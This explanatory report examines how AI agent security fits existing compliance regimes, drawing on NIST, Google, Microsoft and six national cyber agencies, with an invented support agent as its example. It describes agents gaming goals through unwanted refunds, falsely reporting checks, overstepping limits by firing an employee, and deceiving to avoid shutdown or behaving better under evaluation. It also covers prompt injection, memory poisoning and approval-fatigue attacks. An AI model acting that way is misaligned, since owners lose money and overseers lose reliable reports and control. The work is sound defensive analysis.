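# Fitting AI agent security into existing secure-by-design and compliance regimes

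## What AI agents are and how firms show that software is secure

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions through software tools with limited human supervision. Firms use agents to write code, answer customers' questions and move money, and when an agent goes wrong, the firm has to account for it to customers, insurers and regulators. One way to give that account is to treat agent safety as a branch of information security, the discipline of protecting data and computer systems. Information security already has guidance, audits, certificates and laws, and professionals who know how to use them. Under its principle of secure by design, a product's maker, rather than its customer, should remove security flaws before sale and take responsibility for the product's security.

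A firm that fits agent security into existing secure-by-design and compliance regimes can start at once, with auditors its customers already trust, and in some places it earns legal credit for following a recognised framework. But security practice developed to defend against attackers, and an agent can do harm without an attacker being involved. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards and guidance, asked the public how to secure agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, found that respondents widely agreed both that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents and that they need adapting.

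### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer adds scaffolding, which is ordinary software that gives the model instructions, reads its output and carries out the actions the output calls for. The definition in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) also combines at least one generative model with scaffolding that equips it with tools.

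In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent for customer support. When an email arrives, the scaffolding places its text in the model's input next to the shop's instructions. The model outputs a request to look up the sender's account, and the scaffolding runs the lookup and adds the result to the input. The model then outputs a request for a refund, the payment system issues it, and the model writes a closing note on the ticket. At each step, the model works from one growing body of text that holds the shop's instructions, the customer's words and the database results together.

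Many agents also have memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes between the text of the current conversation, notes that last for one session, stores that persist across sessions, and learned patterns of tool use. Security researchers worry most about the persistent stores, because an attacker can plant text in them that steers the agent in an unrelated session weeks later.

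Permissions are the access rights with which the tools run. GovTech's *Elements of agentic systems*, a guide from Singapore's government technology agency, counts the model, tools, instructions and memory as components of the agent, but places access controls in the design of the system around it. This distinction is useful because software outside the model can enforce a permission. The support agent may refund up to $200 without a human's approval, and the payment software rejects any larger unapproved refund, whatever the model outputs. The shop's written policy also allows refunds only for faulty goods, but that rule is a sentence in the agent's instructions that no software checks, so it works only as far as the model follows it. Security people therefore put most of their trust in permissions. Their standard rule for setting them is least privilege, which gives a user or program only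 the access its task needs.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". A NIST project that began as one for "Securing AI Systems" is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order attaches the new term to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. It does not adopt the usual meaning of superintelligence, a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defined "SI agents" in almost the same words NIST had used for AI agents in January. Usage is still uneven. NIST left its older publications as they were, and Giella found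 both terms on departments' websites in December.

### Prompt injection

An AI model receives everything as one body of text, so anyone who can get text in front of an agent may be able to steer it. Prompt injection is an attack that gets an agent to follow instructions placed in the text it reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the applicant for interview, and the model does so. This is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later process.

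David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field that expects, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the data separately so that the database engine never runs the data as a command. They cannot enforce that separation in a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, or mark outside content as data, and both measures lower the odds of a successful attack. Filters that look for known phrases are less effective because an attacker can keep rewording the attack. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have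 a complete fix and that firms should manage it as an ongoing risk.

In practice that means designing the system on the assumption that someone will fool the model. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. Under this rule, a support agent reading a stranger's email could see only that stranger's account, which would contain most leaks. But it also could not issue refunds, because the shop would never let a stranger do that, and refunds are a large part of why the shop wanted an agent. Firms that deploy agents constantly face this trade-off, and many give the agent more access than a cautious security engineer would like.

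### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means only authorized people can see information. Integrity means information and systems stay accurate and nobody alters them improperly. Availability means they work when users need them.

US federal law uses the three properties to define an incident. The definition, cited in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), covers an occurrence that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. It also covers violations of law, of security policies and procedures, and of acceptable use policies. Neither part strictly requires an attacker, but much of the field's vocabulary is defined in terms of one. For example, the draft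 taxonomy for agents that NIST (2026) released in November covers attacks and their mitigations, and it classifies the attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

How well the three properties cover an agent's misbehaviour depends largely on how broadly "integrity" is defined. Chu classifies attacks on agents by the property they damage and treats integrity as the main one at every layer of the system, because the harm appears as actions contrary to the user's intent. On that reading, almost any serious misbehaviour is a loss of integrity. A more traditional auditor would ask whether the data is correct and whether whoever changed it had the right to. By that test, integrity is intact if an agent issues a refund the shop never wanted, as long as the agent was permitted to issue it and the system recorded it accurately.

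NIST's request of January 2026 falls between these readings. It lists attacks and planted backdoors, but also the risk that a model nobody has tampered with may threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its example is specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, describes an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates to avoid reboots. Official accounts of agent security therefore do include harm without an attacker, though NIST's wording covers it only where it affects one of the three properties. The uptime agent clearly qualifies because it leaves the system open to attack, but it is less clear whether an agent that only wastes its owner's money would.

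### From a risk to a certificate

A firm that wants to show that its software is secure usually starts by writing down a risk, for example that the support agent could disclose customers' data. It then chooses a control, which in security means a specific technical or organisational safeguard that an auditor can check, not control over an AI system in general. Here the control might be a setting that lets the agent open only the account attached to the current ticket.

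Next the firm gathers audit evidence, the records that show the control exists and has been working, such as an export of the access settings, six months of logs of the agent's lookups, and a manager's signed review of who can change the settings. An outside auditor may then judge the evidence by reading the records, interviewing staff and testing a sample. Or the firm may judge the evidence itself, declare that it complies, and accept the consequences if the declaration is false. In banking, a government examiner can also be the judge. The OCC (2026), the federal supervisor of US national banks, published a framework for its examiners that covers banks' use of AI in customer service and other activities, and has sections on auditability and internal audit.

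An assessment can end in a certificate, an audit report or legal conformity. A certificate is a certification body's formal statement that an organisation, or sometimes a product, meets a named standard. An audit report is longer and describes the controls, the tests and any exceptions the auditor found. A product has legal conformity when its maker has shown, by a route the law prescribes, that it meets the law's requirements and may go on sale.

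The chain makes promises checkable, because a customer who could never inspect the shop's systems can rely on someone who has. But every later step depends on the first. The auditor mostly checks whether the firm runs the controls it described, within the part of the business it chose to have audited. If nobody at the firm wrote down the risk that an agent would issue unwanted refunds, there may be no control against it and no evidence to examine, and the audit can still find no problems.

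### Four kinds of instrument

The least strict arrangement is the voluntary pledge. CISA, the US agency that helps government and industry defend their networks, runs one called Secure by Design, in which software makers promise to work towards a short list of security goals. Signatories report their own progress without an outside audit, and a firm that falls short mainly risks embarrassment.

A control catalogue lists safeguards in detail and leaves readers to select those that suit a given system. One example is NIST's SP 800-53, which federal agencies must use and other organisations may. A catalogue gains force when a law, a contract or an auditor adopts it. NIST also publishes two broader guides to managing risk. They do not prescribe individual safeguards, and NIST issues no certificate for either. The Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0 sorts security work into six functions: Govern,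 Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover (Witte, 2026, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*). The AI Risk Management Framework covers the wider risks of AI, such as unfairness and unreliability, and treats security as one of several traits of a trustworthy system.

Independent firms certify organisations against management-system standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, writes many of these standards. Auditors check that an organisation assesses its risks, assigns people to deal with them, reviews the results and corrects the problems it finds. They do not certify how its products behave, so an organisation could do all of this conscientiously and still run an agent that makes poor decisions.

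Binding product law applies to the product being sold. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must meet security requirements before it puts a product with digital elements on the European market. Manufacturers may assess many products themselves, but some of the more sensitive ones need assessment by an outside body. Authorities can fine a firm that breaks the rules or order its product off the market, powers that no pledge or certificate gives anyone.

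These instruments build on one another. A lawmaker can accept compliance with a standard as proof that a product meets the law, and a firm seeking a certificate can take its controls from a catalogue. A gap in one instrument can therefore carry over into another.

### Three failures of the support agent

Suppose the shop's agent fails in three separate ways.

In the injected leak, a customer's email contains hidden instructions to send other customers' data to an outside address, and the agent follows them. This is a plain breach of confidentiality, with an attacker and a victim. Security agencies already consider deployments like this one. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that sorts support tickets, where an attacker who compromises a scheduling component reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

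The unsanctioned refunds involve no outsider with bad intent. The shop scores the agent on the number of tickets it closes, and a refund closes a ticket quickly. The agent issues 40 refunds of $150 each, $6,000 in all, for goods that were not faulty. Every payment is under the $200 limit and uses permissions the agent legitimately holds, and the payment log is accurate. Whether this is an incident under the federal definition could depend on whether the shop put its refund rule in an acceptable use policy or in a customer-service handbook. A daily cap on refunds would have limited the harm, and a weekly human check of a few tickets would probably have exposed it, but someone would have had to anticipate the risk to put these ordinary controls in place.

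In the false report, the agent records on a ticket that it checked the customer's purchase records when it had not. No attacker prompted it, and it need not have meant to deceive anyone. A model that has seen many closed tickets may write that it did the check because such tickets usually say so. The entry is false, so the shop's records have arguably lost integrity, even though the agent was authorized to write in them. The scaffolding keeps its own log of tool calls, and comparing it with the note would show that the lookup never took place. If the shop gives the agent's notes to an auditor as evidence that checks happen, the audit will include the error too.

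NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on managing incidents that covers both attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. A firm choosing among pledges, catalogues, certificates and laws today can judge each by which of the three failures it would prevent, detect or require someone to report.

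## How Google and Microsoft presented agent safety as security in 2025

In the spring of 2025, Microsoft and Google each published an account of how AI agents fail and what developers can do about it. Both firms had signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge the year before, and both accounts rely mainly on software security methods. Google counted harm that occurs without an attacker as a security risk, while Microsoft put most of it in a separate list of safety failures.

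### Google's two risks and three principles

In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) name two main risks. One is sensitive data disclosure, in which an agent reveals private information, often because an attacker has tricked it. The other is rogue actions, meaning anything an agent does that is unintended, harmful or against policy. Prompt injection can cause rogue actions, but so can a misunderstanding. An agent told to "email Mike about the project update" may pick the wrong Mike and send him confidential material. Díaz and colleagues attribute such errors to misalignment or misinterpretation, where the agent's actions do not match what its user intended.

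They propose three principles for reducing these risks, each partly familiar to a security auditor. The first is that every agent should have well-defined human controllers. The system has to distinguish its users' instructions from everything else the agent reads, and it should ask a person to confirm critical or irreversible actions, such as large payments. Most of this is identity management, the long-standing practice of establishing who is giving an order and whether they may give it. Prompt injection makes this harder with agents, so a firm has to enforce much of the principle in the software around the model.

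An agent's powers should also be limited, as in least privilege, but with permissions that change with the task. For example, an agent should not be able to delete files while helping with creative writing. This would reduce the damage a confused or hijacked agent could do, but it also complicates an audit. An export of the access settings shows the most an agent could ever do. To check whether the system narrowed permissions when it should have, an auditor would need records of individual decisions.

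Finally, people should be able to observe what an agent does and, where feasible, how it plans. Security teams already log who did what on a system. Google would extend these logs to include the inputs an agent received, the tools it called and, ideally, the intermediate steps of its reasoning.

### Fixed rules and model judgement

Google puts these principles into practice with two layers of defence. The first, which it calls a policy engine, is ordinary software outside the model that intercepts each action before it happens. The engine can allow the action, block it or ask the user to confirm it, depending on factors such as whether money is involved or whether the agent has just read untrusted data. In one example, it blocks any purchase over $500 and asks for confirmation between $100 and $500. An auditor can test that rule by attempting a $501 purchase, and should get the same result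 each time. Fixed rules are weak at handling context. An agent that emails out the contents of a document may be sending a summary its user asked for or leaking secrets, and a simple rule would treat both cases the same way.

The second layer uses AI models to make such judgements. Developers train the agent's main model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them. Smaller guard models scan inputs and outputs for signs of an attack, and a model can also estimate whether the agent's plan is likely to end badly. These methods handle context better, but new attacks can still get past them. Díaz and colleagues consider them inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions. They recommend continuous testing of both layers, including simulated attacks by specialist red teams.

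In the paper's abstract, Díaz and Olive (2025) call all this an "aspirational framework". Parts of it have since become products. Agent identity, monitoring and a gateway for agents' traffic were generally available on Google's cloud platform by July 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls*.

### One set of remedies for attacks and mistakes

Google's later risk map, *Focus on Agents*, splits rogue actions into malicious and accidental ones and assigns the same three controls to both: user approval, limited permissions and observability. This makes sense for fixed rules. A $500 limit stops a $5,000 purchase whether an attacker or a misread web page caused it, and a prompt that shows Mike's full address gives the user a chance to notice the mistake.

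Much of the second layer, however, looks for attacks. A guard model that scans for hidden instructions would find none in an honest request to email Mike. The check on the agent's plan might help, but only if the checking model could tell which Mike the user meant.

Google's bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws, excludes alignment issues, along with prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) ask people to report content-based safety concerns through the feedback tool inside each product, because it captures details that Google's safety teams need to retrain the model. So although Google counts misalignment as a security risk, at least some reports of it go to the safety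 teams for use in retraining, rather than to the bug bounty.

The risk map also lists who can act on each risk. For rogue actions, it lists only "model consumers", not the model's creators. If that means companies that build products on someone else's model, it fits the secure-by-design principle, since those companies make the product. But a shop that assembles its own support agent from a cloud provider's parts would then be a maker too, responsible for securing the agent even though it may know little about how to do that.

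### Microsoft's taxonomy

Microsoft's account came from its AI Red Team. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists 27 ways agents can fail and classifies each as novel or existing, and as a security or safety failure. Novel failures occur only in agents, while existing ones also affect other AI systems but matter more in agents. The 16 security failures involve a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The 11 safety failures typically harm users or society, for example when a biased system gives one group of users worse service.

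Both lists include failures that involve no attacker, so the presence of an attacker does not neatly separate them. The security list includes "excessive agency", with the example of an HR agent that a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee. The agent dismisses the employee without consulting anyone. The safety list includes "misinterpretation of instructions", where a user says "get rid of it" about one record in a database and the agent deletes the whole table. Most security teams would call that a loss of availability and have good remedies for it, such as backups and limits on deletion, but a firm that gave its security team only the security list would miss it.

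Bryan and colleagues demonstrate one of the security failures, memory poisoning, on an email assistant built with OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The assistant could decide what to store in its long-term memory. The team planted an instruction in a harmless-looking email to forward sensitive messages about the company's code to an outside address. They ran 30 test emails, ten of which concerned code and called for a reply. The assistant followed the planted instruction in four of those ten cases and had not checked its memory in the other six. When the team changed the assistant's instructions to encourage it to check its memory before replying, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

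Ten emails are too few for a reliable rate, but the attack worked better here because the assistant consulted its memory, which most developers would want it to do. The assistant also kept handling unrelated emails correctly, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect anything. The suggested remedies are to require outside approval before anything enters the memory and to validate what the agent retrieves before it acts. Security engineers know both kinds of measures well.

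In *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the post that launched the taxonomy, Microsoft recommends that engineers use the taxonomy to augment their Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), the company's process for building security into software from the design stage onwards. For the safety failures, Bryan and colleagues drew on a separate company document, the Responsible AI Standard.

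Microsoft's second version, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), followed a year of testing deployed agents and adds seven failure modes. Six are things an adversary does, such as hiding instructions in an image that the agent will look at. The seventh, in which an agent reveals details of its own design, matters mainly because it helps attackers. The team's job is to attack systems, so it naturally found more ways of attacking them, but the additions do little for the safety list.

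### The support agent under Google's principles

Google's principles work best against the injected leak, since an agent that can access only the current ticket's account has no other customers' data to send. Díaz and colleagues also suggest a rule against sending external email just after the agent has read something from a known suspicious source. A support agent's job is to answer strangers' emails, so the shop would probably need a different rule, such as allowing replies only to the address on the ticket.

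Google's example thresholds, if applied to the unsanctioned refunds, would have required a person to confirm each $150 payment, but the shop's own limit did not. Google staff members Saboo and Dong (2026) built a refund agent in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* and tested it with a customer's demand for $10,000 on a $149 order. Software outside the model blocks the payment because it exceeds the value of the order. Like the shop's limit, though, the software lets smaller refunds through, and it allows one for $149 without checking whether the goods were really damaged. The agent also signs each refund cryptographically, which proves which agent issued it but not that the shop owed the customer the money.

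The shop could lower its limit so that a person approves every refund, but this only works if the person pays attention. When Microsoft tested deployed agents, its red team bypassed human approval more consistently than any other safeguard, in part by sending people requests until they grew tired and approved one they should have refused. An agent that closes tickets by refunding them could unintentionally cause the same fatigue.

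Catching the false report requires comparing the agent's note with the logs. Kannan, Sizemore and Herriford, in *Building secure multi-agent systems on Google Cloud*, describe a warranty claims system that allows this comparison. One agent writes a summary of each case, and the platform separately logs what the agents did. But the employee who approves each replacement reads a short summary prepared by the system, which could repeat a false statement unless the system checks it against the logs. Microsoft advises developers to generate approval requests from the underlying tool calls rather than from the agent's own description. An approver could then notice that no lookup had taken place.

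### The argument from convenience

Much of the case for handling agents through software security is convenience. Agents are software, and software security already has tested controls, buyers who ask for them, and trained auditors. A firm can therefore deal with agent risk soonest by using those existing controls and auditors. Neither Google nor Microsoft makes this argument in full, but both have published material relevant to its premises.

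Google and Microsoft also don't say that they chose a security framing because it is easy to certify. Díaz and colleagues name no certificate or government framework, and mention compliance only in passing, as something a data leak can violate. In another paper on AI security, Google (2025) calls securing AI systems a prerequisite for regulatory compliance, but doesn't give this as a reason for how it classifies agent failures. The documents also make sense as ordinary security work, though a reader may still suspect a commercial motive. In *Google's approach to AI Agents*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the security specialist Adam Shostack reads Google's paper as a high-level threat model, a document security engineers write to set out what could go wrong with a system. Microsoft's document came from a red team, which would be expected to use the methods it knew.

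The premise that agents are software holds for everything around the model, where permissions, payment limits and logs work much as they do in any other program. It fits the model itself less well. Microsoft (2026) argues in a discussion of the SDL that conventional software has clear boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts, and that AI systems dissolve them. Google Cloud calls for "a new security paradigm" for agents, and analysts at theCUBE Research argue that firms cannot manage AI security as an extension of their existing application security programmes. Microsoft still extended the SDL, adding guidance on agents' identities, memory and shutdown. That seems reasonable, because many of the useful safeguards are outside the model.

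The auditors and buyers exist, and the process can be quick. Google launched its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on 22 April 2026, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *With Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google brings agentic development and control* (2026). By 16 July, Google Cloud listed the platform as covered by its ISO 27001 certificate, its SOC reports (auditors' reports on a service provider's controls) and its certification for handling payment cards, in the same table as its databases and file storage. The platform had a head start because it grew out of an older product, Vertex AI. However, Google Cloud's *Compliance certifications and security controls* excludes Antigravity, Google's agent-based coding tool, from the ISO certificates and SOC reports when customers use it within Gemini Enterprise.

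In its guidance for people building agents, Microsoft says that agents hosted on its platforms "inherit" its security commitments and compliance certifications. An audit in March 2026 found no faults in how Microsoft manages AI for its Copilot assistant, but Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* points out that the resulting certificate does not cover any customer's permissions or agent rollout. A shop that hosted its support agent with Microsoft would get a certified platform, but it would still have to set the refund limit and enforce the refund policy itself.

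It is less clear that the controls have been tested enough. Least privilege and logging have a long record and carry over to agents fairly well. Human approval also has a long record, but Microsoft's red team repeatedly bypassed it. Guard models are new, and Microsoft notes that AI's novel risks come without "decades of hardened best practices".

The conclusion that agent risk can be handled soonest through software security therefore holds for most attacks, and for accidents that a fixed limit or a restricted permission happens to stop, but not for an agent that does the wrong thing within its permissions. In that case the firm first has to work out what the right thing was and write a check for it, and it can't get that from a security catalogue. Starting with security is still sensible, and six national cybersecurity agencies gave similar advice in 2026. But a firm that starts there will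 need another reason to go further, since its buyers may be satisfied with a security certificate.

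## The 2026 joint guidance from six national cybersecurity agencies

On 1 May 2026, ASD's ACSC published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with CISA, the NSA and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It argues more directly than Google or Microsoft had that agents should be handled through existing security frameworks. The agencies recommend more than 100 practices for the developers who build agents, the vendors who sell them and the operators who run them. The guidance is advisory, and no auditor certifies firms against it and no authority fines them for ignoring it, though a customer could write parts of it into a contract.

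### The case for existing frameworks

The agencies want organisations to manage agent security within their established cybersecurity frameworks, not as a separate discipline. Their main reason is that AI systems are IT systems. They run on software and hardware and communicate over networks, so they face many of the same threats as other IT. Agents also constantly exchange data with ordinary databases and email servers, which makes it hard to separate AI risk from other cyber risk. Under one framework, organisations can apply familiar principles to both, such as secure by design, identity management and defence in depth (overlapping safeguards in case one fails). The agencies consider this especially important for agents because autonomy can amplify conventional risks.

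The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the same case in a blog post that New Business republished, describing many of the risks as "not new" and giving access control, supply chains, monitoring and incident response as examples. Tightening access controls for agents also better protects a firm against attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster. In June, the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies urged organisations to prioritise foundational security practices because of such attacks, according to NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*.

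An appendix to the joint guidance lists what an organisation should have in place before it adopts agents, and nearly all of it would suit any software. The list includes least privilege, credentials that expire when a job is done, checks on suppliers and a tested incident response plan. One item, designing the system so that people can detect signs of deception, is specific to AI. Under another item, organisations should use only components that the owner "fully understands", including their possible external effects. This looks routine, but a firm that took it literally could not deploy an agent, because nobody fully understands a large language model. The agencies themselves describe agents' decision-making as opaque.

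### Five groups of risk

ASD's ACSC and its partners sort the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. In the agencies' scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Nobody reviews the permissions after launch, and other agents come to trust whatever the procurement agent sends them. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. The fraud takes longer to detect because the logs show a trusted agent apparently doing its job. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, and it was known in ordinary software long before AI agents. The established remedies are narrower permissions, regular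 reviews and a fresh check each time the agent requests an action.

Design and configuration risks arise from how an organisation sets up the system. If the software checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, for example, an attacker can exploit an approval that should have lapsed. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. One agent may make up a fact that the next accepts as true, and the error spreads. Accountability risks arise because it is hard to work out why something happened. Several agents may have contributed to a decision, the logs may be long and fragmented, and the same prompt may produce a different action the next time, so an investigator cannot rely on replaying the error. The agencies warn that this may make it hard for an organisation to demonstrate compliance. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use audits to account for an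 agent's actions.

### Misbehaviour as a security risk

The behaviour group covers ways that agents may "act unexpectedly, cause harm, or become exploitable". Some of these risks come from attackers who manipulate agents through prompt injection or corrupted training data, while the rest can arise without an attacker. An agent may find a loophole in its goal (specification gaming) or misread a vague instruction. It may deceive people, for instance by misrepresenting its actions to avoid being shut down, hiding a vulnerability it has found, or behaving better when it appears to be under evaluation. It may also have capabilities that its designers never intended, or combine its tools in a sequence nobody foresaw.

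The agencies link most of these to security through their consequences. A loophole may open a vulnerability, and unforeseen capabilities make it hard to assess a system's security before deployment. But the agencies' description of specification gaming also covers shortcuts that merely defeat the goal's purpose. The joint guidance is therefore broader than NIST's January 2026 request, and clearly covers an agent that only wastes its owner's money.

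The scenario for this group covers less than the definition does. An organisation gives an agent write access across its devices' file systems so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. This is another confused deputy, and least privilege would have prevented it. The agencies give no full scenario for an agent that games its goal or deceives anyone. Of their five scenarios, only the one about accountability, in which several agents jointly produce a wrong payment or record, clearly has no attacker.

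### Familiar controls and new ones

The recommended practices do address the harder behaviour risks. For specification gaming, the agencies suggest adversarial testing and reward modelling, in which developers train a model to score an agent's behaviour and include security constraints in the score. Reward modelling is a machine learning technique that would be new to most security teams. It is also done by whoever trains the agent's model, so an organisation that uses another company's model can do little about it. The agencies also tell operators to watch for "goal drift" by comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline. Security teams already make such comparisons, but usually of settings, which software can read line by line. They can check the written goal in an agent's instructions just as easily, but they have to infer the goal it is actually pursuing from what it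 does.

To counter deception, the agencies mainly recommend that operators use independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs, and keep agents in environments where they cannot write to those logs. Accountants have long checked what people report against separate records, and an auditor could test this control without knowing anything about language models. The agencies also recommend interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model. These tools are new to security, and an auditor would have no settled way to judge their results.

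The agencies recommend red teaming and capability elicitation to look for unforeseen capabilities. Security teams know red teaming well, but most are less familiar with elicitation, which means trying to draw out the most a model can do, for example by sampling many responses to one prompt and keeping the best. The agencies also advise testing with different tools, levels of autonomy and timing, which should make it harder for an agent to behave well only during tests. An auditor can confirm that a firm ran these tests, but not that they found all of the agent's capabilities.

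The familiar controls mostly limit or record what a misbehaving agent does, while the new practices mostly try to find out whether it will misbehave. The familiar controls are easier to audit, and they work even if the tests were wrong. The UK's NCSC recommended them again in August 2026, after several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, its interim advice was to isolate higher-risk agents, restrict their access, keep the ability to halt them immediately and avoid relying solely on safeguards built into the model.

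### What the agencies concede

The agencies acknowledge that the relevant standards are immature and that security tools for agents have gaps. Two widely used catalogues of AI threats focus on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. Agent evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording, and they only partially reflect real deployments. The agencies conclude that these weaknesses make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". This is probably the document's most important admission for a firm seeking certification, because auditors rely on such tests to form their opinions.

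The agencies also accept that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. Under separation of duties, for example, firms require two employees to approve a large payment because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or join in the same fraud. The agencies recommend something similar for agents, with several agents approving actions with moderate stakes and a human added when the stakes are high. But two agents built on the same model may well make the same mistake, and the agencies warn that agents accept one another's false outputs. The second approval might therefore add very little, even though a log would show both.

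Because risks often emerge from interactions between an agent's parts, the agencies also call for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). This method assumes that accidents can happen even when no component has failed (Leveson, *STPA Handbook*). *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its sensors detected a vibration as its legs deployed, its computer shut down the descent engines as specified, and the lander crashed.

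None of this strictly contradicts the central claim, which is about where agent security belongs in an organisation. The agencies ask for AI-specific practices alongside the established ones, and never argue that the established ones are enough. Their critics also partly agree with them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that agents concentrate autonomy and access in ways that "existing governance approaches struggle to manage", but it includes permission frameworks among its priorities and focuses on the system around the model. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) notes that OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, treats agents as a distinct security problem because they add tools and autonomy to the risks of language models. The joint guidance itself recommends OWASP's work for threat modelling. Agent security can be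 a distinct problem and still belong to an existing discipline, as cloud security does. The risk is that a busy firm may take the advice to use its existing framework to mean that its existing controls are enough.

### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies give their most restrictive advice in the introduction, where they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This does not fit easily with their opening observation that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, their later discussion of high-stakes actions, or their concluding advice about "beginning with" low-risk tasks. The agencies do not define "low-risk", and leave each organisation to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

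Some of the partners have since presented the advice more loosely. CISA advised organisations to "begin with" low-risk uses in its announcement, carried by HSToday as *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*. Its email bulletin on the day of publication (CISA, 2026) left out the restriction to low-risk uses but warned against broad access. *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, from the law firm A&O Shearman, also describes a progressive approach that starts with lower-risk tasks. However, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) still contained the word "only" after a September update.

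If the advice is just to start small, it is ordinary caution, since security teams introduce most new technology through pilots. Prompt injection also gives them a good reason to go slowly with agents, whether or not the agents have misaligned goals. David C of the UK's NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, argues that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection.

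The stricter version of the advice, to avoid sensitive tasks whatever the controls, is a larger concession because it implies that the agencies do not yet trust the controls to be enough. Established frameworks normally allow technology to be used for sensitive work, with stronger controls for higher risks. Hospitals store medical records in databases, and banks move money with software. The agencies' conclusion supports this reading. They tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The agencies therefore do acknowledge a gap, though it includes attacks as well as misbehaviour. There are some standards to build on, such as ETSI EN 304 223, which the UK's post recommends. This European standard sets baseline security requirements for AI systems,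 including agents.

### The support agent's three failures

An agent that reads customers' accounts and issues refunds is not doing low-risk, non-sensitive work, so under the strict advice the shop would not deploy it in its present form. The shop could perhaps use an agent to sort tickets and draft replies, and leave the accounts and refunds to its staff.

If the shop deploys it anyway but follows the recommended practices, the injected leak has to get past several safeguards. The agencies recommend filters for malicious instructions, which they expect to help only partially, and narrow permissions that the system verifies at each request. They also recommend data loss prevention software, which stops sensitive information from leaving, and human approval before an agent sends data out of the network when an error would do serious harm. The permissions alone would probably contain the leak,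 as under Google's principles.

The unsanctioned refunds are specification gaming, which the guidance treats as a security risk, but preventing them is harder. A single $150 refund would probably rank as low-impact and go through without approval, and the agencies' proposed rate limits are meant for computing resources. Anomaly detection might flag a surge in refunds, but if the agent had refunded freely since its first day, the surge would be part of the baseline. STPA suits this case well because the ticket score, the $200 limit and the payment log all worked as designed. A good analyst would ask what happens when the shop scores an agent on closed tickets and lets it close them by issuing refunds, but the shop would have to commission that analysis before it knew it had a problem.

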